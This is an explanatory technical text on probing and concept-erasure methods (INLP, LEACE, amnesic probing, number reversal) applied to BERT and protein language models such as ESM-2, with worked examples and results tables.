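If the readout skips the dense layer and goes straight from a normalization to the output matrix, each amino acid's score is a weighted sum of the normalized hidden state. High agreement would then be much better evidence of linear decodability. Low agreement would be harder to interpret, because the readout omits a step that ESM-2 used throughout training. A translator could make up for the dense layer's missing matrix but not for the GELU that follows it, so the translator's remaining error after the last layer would indicate how much the GELU matters. Nobody has reported this linearized-head test for BERT.

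Anyone who repeats the study can distinguish the two cases by applying the direct readout after the last layer. If the readout uses the whole head, it reproduces the model's output exactly, so the KL divergence is zero. The description of the tuned lens also needs clarifying. The main text mentions a separate prediction head for each layer, while the appendix describes a linear adapter in front of the model's own unembedding. A separate head could be more flexible than the adapter, especially if it had its own GELU.

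*Retrieval and competition* (2026) uses a different method to read a protein model's last hidden state. It examines how the model predicts methionine, the usual first amino acid of a protein, when the first position is masked. The study calculates the gradient of each amino acid's score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise that score fastest. If the head were linear and had no normalization, each amino acid's gradient would be the same in every protein. With a nonlinear head, the gradient can vary. The study averages its comparisons over the test proteins, but the variation before averaging would show how far the head is from linear on real inputs.

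### A linear probe for the missing amino acid

The small amino-acid vocabulary inflates agreement scores, but it also makes a direct linear probe practical. A probe that maps hidden states of 1,280 numbers to 20 amino acids has 25,620 parameters, roughly a thousandth of what an equivalent probe for BERT-large would have.

In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) masked 15% of the amino acids in 10,000 proteins and fitted a linear probe of this kind to every layer of several ESM-2 models. The loss fell almost continuously with depth but rose slightly at the last layer. For comparison, assigning each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 5% would give a loss of 3.00 per position.

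The probes give more direct evidence than any translator does. The missing amino acid becomes easier to decode linearly through nearly the whole network, even though ESM-2's nonlinear head doesn't require this. The head may also explain why decoding gets slightly worse at the end, since the last hidden state only has to suit the head's dense layer and GELU. The probes predict the original amino acid rather than the model's choice, so their results aren't comparable with agreement scores. The results are consistent with late refinement, because the loss can fall while the model's top choice stays the same.

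How much the deeper layers help depends on the protein. Joeres and colleagues repeated the test on proteins from environmental samples with less than 30% sequence identity to anything in UniProt, the database behind most of these models' training data. In the early layers, the losses were similar for these unfamiliar proteins and for familiar ones, but in the deeper layers, the loss fell much further for the familiar ones. The deeper layers may therefore draw on what the model has learned about related proteins, in which case a test on familiar families would overstate how well the result generalizes.

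### Secondary structure and binding sites

Joeres and colleagues also probed 13 models for biological concepts. Two of these concepts apply to single amino acids, so they are the closest equivalents to part of speech. *Secondary structure* is the local shape of the chain, such as a helix or a strand, and is divided into either three or eight classes. A *binding site* is where a protein attaches to another molecule, in this case a small one.

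The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients for the linear probe on each model's best layer. A perfect probe scores 1, and a baseline that always predicts the most common class scores 0.

| Model | Secondary structure, 3 classes | Secondary structure, 8 classes | Binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.635 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 0.700 | 0.574 | 0.241 |
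| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.339 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.332 |
| ESMC, 600 million | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.350 |
| ProGen2 Medium (left-to-right) | 0.588 | 0.480 | 0.242 |

Secondary structure is clearly decodable, but binding sites are only weakly so. The smallest ESM-2 beats the far larger ProGen2 Medium on secondary structure, probably because it can use the amino acids on both sides of each position. BERT-large had a similar advantage over much larger left-to-right models on syntax. But ProGen2 Medium does better on binding sites, so context from both sides doesn't always outweigh size.

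Accuracy rose steadily with depth in most models for concepts that apply to single amino acids, but it usually peaked earlier for properties of whole proteins, such as stability. Across all tasks, linear probes worked best on the last layer in only 39 of 186 cases. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) similarly reports that selecting intermediate layers for each protein and task improved predictions of non-structural properties by 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points.

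Joeres and colleagues attribute the difference to the models being trained to predict single amino acids. They tested this by training a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 further on six whole-protein tasks. Accuracy on the new task then generally rose up to the last layer, while the probes for missing amino acids got worse.

A nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts a label from the ten most similar hidden states, served as a nonlinear comparison. Its best layer was typically within two layers of the linear probe's, so the pattern across layers doesn't depend on using a linear probe. But this comparison can't measure how much nonlinear information remains, because a nearest-neighbour probe can't reproduce every linear probe.

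*Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) compares a linear probe on ESM-2's averaged hidden states with a larger nonlinear model, a graph neural network, at classifying enzymes by the reaction they speed up. The linear probe reached 84.1% accuracy with only about 9,000 parameters, and the graph network scored 7.1 points higher. The linear result is a ceiling only for linear probes on averaged hidden states, although the paper treats it as the ceiling for ESM-2 without structural reasoning. The graph network also used the protein's three-dimensional structure, so the 7.1 points don't measure how much information ESM-2 stores nonlinearly.

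The main results of Joeres and colleagues also don't include an untrained ESM-2 as a control. One would be useful because some amino acids favour helices and others disrupt them, so a probe could predict part of the secondary structure from the visible amino acid and its neighbours. *InterPLM* (2024) used such a control when searching for interpretable features, comparing ESM-2 with a copy whose weights had been shuffled. The same copy would also work as a control for linear probes.

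### Protein layers and BERT layers

Researchers disagree about whether protein models process concepts in a fixed order, as Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. A comparison of eight ESM-2 and AMPLIFY models on 22 concepts, listed on Mila's page for Shawn Whitfield, found such an order. Basic chemical properties were clearest in early layers, secondary structure came next, and protein domains (larger functional units) were clearest in the middle. Joeres and colleagues found no fixed progression from simple to complex. The best layer depended on how closely the task resembled the training task.

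That explanation doesn't fit BERT as well. Part of speech and inflection also apply to single tokens, so we would expect them to become easier to decode until near the end, but both peak around the middle of BERT. This may be because a separate record of a word's part of speech adds little once BERT has narrowed its prediction to that word. A choice between twenty amino acids leaves much more of the protein's structure unspecified, which may be why ESM-2 keeps structural information to the end.

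## Removing or changing linear information to test whether BERT uses it

The probes on BERT and on protein models show which concepts we can decode from a hidden state, but not whether the model uses them. To test this, researchers edit the hidden states to remove or reverse a concept, then measure how the predictions change.

Experiments that remove or change linear information indicate that BERT's predictions depend on linear information about part of speech and grammatical number. How strongly they depend on it is less certain, because the measured effect of removing a concept can vary severalfold with the removal method.

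### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reason that if BERT uses a word's part of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. They remove it with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). They train a linear probe on frozen hidden states, delete the directions the probe uses, and repeat with a new probe on what is left. They stop when a probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

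For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, the deletion is a projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

After the projection, $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every hidden state, so the probe gives all words the same score. A probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, and the projection removes all those directions at once.

We can try one step on the six invented nouns we used to introduce linear probes, where the weights were $w = (1, 1)$. For the plural noun at $(4, 2)$, $w \cdot h = 6$ and $\|w\|^2 = 2$, so we subtract $\frac{6}{2} \times (1, 1) = (3, 3)$ and get $(1, -1)$.

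| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| singular | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| singular | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| singular | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| plural | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| plural | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| plural | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

Both classes now average (0, 0), and a new linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than by giving each class a probability of 50%, so one step is enough here. But a nonlinear probe could still use distance from the centre to classify five of the six nouns correctly, because two of the plural nouns are farther from the centre than any singular noun.

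The procedure needs many more steps in BERT, and deleting that many directions could harm predictions regardless of what the directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they added the correct label back to the edited hidden state and retrained the final word-scoring step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the concept can explain the damage.

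At masked positions, this second control is too lenient because the correct label gives BERT a hint it did not originally have about the hidden word. Adding back the correct part of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%.

### What happens when concepts are missing

Elazar and colleagues first edited BERT-base's last layer, using six properties of words. The table shows how often BERT predicted the original word after these edits. Without them, it did so for 94% of visible tokens and 57–58% of masked ones.

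| Property removed | Visible: concept (%) | Visible: random (%) | Masked: concept (%) | Masked: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation (41 types) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of phrase | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of phrase | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

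The clearest result came from removing part of speech, labelled with 12 tags, which lowered BERT's prediction accuracy at masked positions by 24 points. Removing as many random directions lowered it by only 2. Removing information about where phrases start barely changed the predictions, even though a linear probe identified phrase starts at visible words with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

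The masked result for syntactic relations is not evidence about whether BERT uses syntax. INLP and the control each deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of a hidden state, so no information about the sentence can have survived either edit.

Removing the 12 tags reduced BERT's accuracy at masked positions most for words with mainly grammatical functions. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". The larger drop for grammatical words makes sense, because knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

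### Damage to correlated features

The main objection to this method is that a probe for one concept also relies on others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it is difficult to train a classifier without it also using features that are merely correlated with its label. Deleting the classifier's direction also damages those features.

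Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes grammatical number, and the second encodes whether the previous word is "many". The two are correlated, so the probe might learn weights of (2, 1). The projection then changes a hidden state of (0, 1), which has no number information in its first coordinate, to (−0.4, 0.8). This weakens the information about the previous word and puts a false value in the number coordinate. INLP may repeat this kind of edit dozens of times.

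### Erasing a concept in one step

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) avoid training any probes. They prove that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state.

One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the usual probe losses, which means that a probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. If all classes have the same average hidden state, a linear probe also gives them the same average score. Its loss is therefore at least that of a probe that always outputs this score.

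Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with a single formula:

$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P M\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state over all classes. The matrix $M$ *whitens* the hidden states, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and $M^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Among all linear edits with an added constant that give the same guarantee, this one changes the hidden states least in average squared distance.

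*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one whitened direction for a concept with only two values. INLP deleted 36 directions to remove another two-valued concept, whether a word starts a phrase, from the representations of visible words.

On the six nouns, LEACE makes the same edit as the projection, except that it keeps the result centred on the original average, about (2.33, 2.33), instead of (0, 0). This is useful in BERT because the rest of the network was trained on hidden states centred on their usual average.

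The guarantee covers the loss on the data used to fit the method, not accuracy. After the edit, a linear rule that labels a noun "plural" if its first coordinate is more than 0.75 above the average gets four of the six nouns right, while guessing would get three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about ranking. If one group's scores are −1, −1 and 2 and the other's are all 0, with three scores in each group, the averages are equal, but the second group's score is higher in two thirds of the cross-group pairs.

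In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender on BERT's last layer to chance. A linear classifier could still predict the person's profession from the edited hidden states with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before the edit.

### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments with methods that alter the hidden states less. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, the difference between the average hidden state of that class and the average of all the others. The figures below are for masked positions, where BERT's original accuracy was 57.0%. The accuracy after random removal is in brackets.

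| Method | Syntactic relation (%) | Part of speech, 45 tags (%) | Part of speech, 12 tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0 (9.2) | 13.9 (4.7) | 33.3 (54.3) |
| Mean projection | 44.6 (56.7) | 34.2 (56.7) | 48.6 (56.9) |
| LEACE | 48.2 (56.5) | 37.6 (56.6) | 50.4 (56.7) |

With LEACE, removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of 24, and removing syntactic relations lowered it by 9 instead of 40. The original estimates of how much BERT depends on these concepts therefore seem much too high. But the remaining losses were much larger than those from random removal. This was also true at visible tokens, where erasing the 45 tags with LEACE reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%.

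With INLP, random removal did more damage than concept removal in two of the three columns. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude from this that INLP fails to show that BERT uses the concept. This result also meant they could not reproduce the original finding for the 45 tags at visible tokens.

A flaw in the control probably explains this result. INLP produced 738 directions for syntactic relations, but many of them overlapped, so the edit removed only 425 independent dimensions. The control used 738 random directions, which are almost always linearly independent, so it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. The hidden states before and after random removal had an average cosine similarity of 0.19, close to the $\sqrt{30/768} \approx 0.20$ expected if only 30 dimensions remained.

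The controls for the gentler methods, by contrast, change the hidden states too little. Removing 41 random directions left the hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, while removing syntactic relations with LEACE left them at 0.89. The concept edit was larger, so some of its extra damage may be due to its size. Random edits of the same size would be a better comparison. The results also come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated checks gave similar results.

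Gentler methods such as LEACE avoid the unnecessary damage of repeated projections, but they can still remove information about correlated features. If nouns follow "the" more often than verbs do, the average hidden states of nouns and verbs will also differ in what they encode about the previous word. LEACE has to remove that difference to keep its guarantee, even though the difference isn't information about nouns as such.

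*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer method, SPLINCE, which erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the labels of another task. SPLINCE can't solve the problem for word prediction. A word such as "dog" almost always has the same part of speech, so preserving everything that correlates with particular words also preserves what correlates with their part of speech.

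### Effects by layer

Elazar and colleagues also removed each concept from earlier layers and let the remaining layers run. At visible tokens, removing the 12 parts of speech had its greatest effect at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points. At masked positions, the effect was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12.

*LEACE* repeats the test at visible tokens with 18 parts of speech. Its edit reduced the rank of the hidden states by only 17, compared with 360 for INLP. Erasure had little effect on word prediction until layer 8, and the largest drop was again at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers, but the paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

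A small effect from editing layer 5 may mean that BERT uses the removed information but can rebuild it, since each remaining layer gives it another chance to recover the concept. Elazar and colleagues measured such recovery by removing information about 12 parts of speech from one layer and training new probes on the later ones. After an edit to any of the first seven layers at visible tokens, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after an edit to a layer in the second half.

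At masked positions, by contrast, probes on later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy after removal at layer 2, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. This could mean that BERT depends on early information about the missing word's part of speech, or it could result from INLP's damage to other features. The layer-by-layer test in *LEACE* doesn't cover masked positions.

Erasing a concept at every layer is one way to prevent the model from recovering it. *LEACE* does this for left-to-right models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part-of-speech information increased the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The paper reports no such experiment on BERT.

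### Readers that can recover an erased concept

Linear erasure may not stop BERT from using a concept, even without further layers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies what happens when another classifier reads the edited hidden states. The paper defines a concept as *log-linearly guarded* if a linear probe with a softmax can't predict it better than a constant guess.

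"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" studies guarded concepts, meaning concepts that linear probes can't predict from the representation. It proves that when a guarded concept has two values, the output of a linear classifier with two possible outputs can't reveal it. The proof uses a simplified family of probes whose probabilities can take only two values. The guarantee fails when the classifier has more outputs, even if its scores are linear.

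Suppose BERT must choose between four nouns, and the hidden states after erasure are as follows.

| Correct word | Number | Hidden state | Word's vector in the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | plural | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| cats | plural | (−1, −1) | (−5, −5) |
| dog | singular | (1, −1) | (5, −5) |
| cat | singular | (−1, 1) | (−5, 5) |

The plural states and the singular states both average (0, 0), so if the four states are equally common, no linear probe for number can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But a linear head followed by a softmax predicts every word correctly, because choosing among four words divides the plane into quarters, while a linear probe for number can only divide it in half. At (1, 1), for example, "dogs" scores 10, "cats" scores −10, and the other two words score 0, which gives "dogs" a probability of more than 99.9%. The number can then be read from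 the predicted word.

BERT's head chooses among about 30,000 words and contains a GELU. When the edit is in an intermediate layer, the edited representation goes to another transformer layer, whose attention weights and feed-forward sub-layer are nonlinear. All of these can in principle use information that no linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues note that earlier work, including the amnesic probing study, had implied that a linear prediction layer could not recover an erased concept.

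A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore better evidence than no drop. If accuracy falls much more than after a comparable random edit, BERT was probably using the linear information or something correlated with it. If accuracy stays the same, as it did for phrase boundaries, BERT may not use the concept, or it may use a nonlinear version that the edit left intact. Erasing nonlinear information too would help, but *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept is intractable without damaging other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

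### How many dimensions a concept occupies

LEACE removes few directions because it calculates them from class averages. We can also ask how few directions are enough to *read* a concept. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, first reduce each hidden state to $d$ weighted sums, then train a nonlinear probe on those. They look for the smallest $d$ at which accuracy is within five points of the best they can achieve. In BERT-base, they found these values:

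| Layer | Part of speech: accuracy (%) | Part of speech: dimensions | Random labels per word: dimensions | Type of syntactic relation: dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| 1 | 84 | 5 | 128 | 6 |
| 4 | 88 | 6 | 128 | 5 |
| 8 | 88 | 7 | 256 | 5 |
| 12 | 85 | 10 | 256 | 6 |

A probe can distinguish 45 parts of speech using ten dimensions or fewer. It needs far more for random labels because it has to tell individual words apart. Predicting which word another word attaches to in the syntax tree takes 13 to 20 dimensions.

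These small numbers are compatible with the hundreds of directions that INLP deletes, because INLP continues until a linear probe can no longer detect the concept, while Hernandez and Andreas stop at the first subspace that is good enough. BERT may well encode the same concept again in the other dimensions. With a five-point tolerance, the subspace may also miss rare distinctions that need extra dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas used nonlinear probes to read these linear subspaces. Linear probes were slightly less accurate, which suggests that most but not all of the information is linearly decodable.

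Hernandez and Andreas tested whether BERT uses these subspaces by removing one of them from the last layer at a masked position, in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where "senators" might lead BERT to predict a plural verb. A three-dimensional subspace distinguished verb forms, and a four-dimensional one distinguished noun forms.

Removing the verb subspace reduced BERT's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, but had little effect on its choice between singular and plural nouns. Removing the noun subspace affected the choice of noun form, but had little effect on the choice of verb form. BERT still gave most of the same probability to the right part of speech. The total probability of verbs in the verb's position fell only from 54% to 50% without the verb subspace, and the probability of nouns in the subject's position fell from 85% to 82%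 without the noun subspace.

Each edit removes less than 1% of the dimensions and impairs one choice while leaving a similar choice intact. This selectivity is a good control against general damage and shows how precise such a small edit can be. When Hernandez and Andreas used INLP instead, the effects were stronger but less controlled.

Bias researchers often assume that a single direction captures a person's gender. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer asked whether linear methods also work for attributes such as ethnicity and dialect. For BERT and many other models, they averaged the last hidden states of each text and compared a linear layer with a multilayer perceptron.

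The linear layer did very slightly better than the multilayer perceptron overall and on BERT alone, but the multilayer perceptron did better on DeBERTa and on a large dataset of online comments. Even when the two perform equally well, a concept may not be linearly decodable. On a score where 1 is perfect, BERT's linear layer reached 1.00 for gender in biographies but only 0.15 for the groups targeted in a hate-speech dataset. The multilayer perceptron was about as bad on those groups, so the hidden states may lack the information, or the labels may be inconsistent.

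The linear layer uses one weighted sum for each group, so its successes show that one direction can be enough to read an attribute. The experiment didn't test whether other directions also contain the attribute, which we would need to know before removing it.

### Reversing the number of a subject

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse grammatical number rather than remove it. This gives a more specific prediction, because a successful reversal should make BERT consistently wrong when choosing between "is" and "are", whereas general damage might make it choose at random, with 50% accuracy.

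They used INLP to find $k$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of length 1 that distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. They then changed the hidden state along these directions:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the projection from amnesic probing. With $\alpha = 2$, it reverses the sign of each coordinate, so a value of 3 becomes −3. Hao and Linzen focus on $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, which had the strongest effect. This setting turns 3 into −12.

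The test sentences had a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy". Before the edit, BERT-base gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 91.7% of cases. Editing every position at layer 8 made it wrong in 84.6% of cases. Editing only the subject's position at that layer made it wrong in 42.5%, so the information was already spread over several positions by then.

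The spread depends on the sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Editing the subject, either alone or together with "admires", had no effect on such sentences. In sentences without this clue, editing the subject at any layer from 0 to 6 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

At layers 10 to 12, the edit at first had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied it to every position. They had trained the probes for these directions on the hidden states of subjects. When they trained probes at the position of the main verb instead and edited layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. BERT still had a usable linear encoding of number, but at a different position from the one where the first probes were trained. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks such an encoding.

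Results were similar on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT's predictions for those words didn't get worse. When they edited eight random directions instead, perplexity increased about 53-fold.

Hao and Linzen conclude that the linear encoding of number *determines* BERT's choice of verb. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the encoding can control the choice. An edit with $\alpha = 5$ pushes the hidden states well beyond a simple reversal and might override other encodings of number that BERT normally uses. They report the same pattern for $\alpha = 2$, but with smaller effects. The sentences also follow a fixed template, and in ordinary text other clues may affect BERT's choice.

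The result at layer 12 is also evidence about BERT's nonlinear head, since only the head processes the last hidden state at a masked position. In the earlier example of a nonlinear head, moving a hidden state in a fixed direction changed "is" to "are" in one case and "are" to "is" in another. If BERT's head worked that way for number, reversing a few linear coordinates would not make it predict the wrong verb more than 90% of the time. The head seems to respond to number much as a linear probe would, at least when the choice is between singular and plural verbs.
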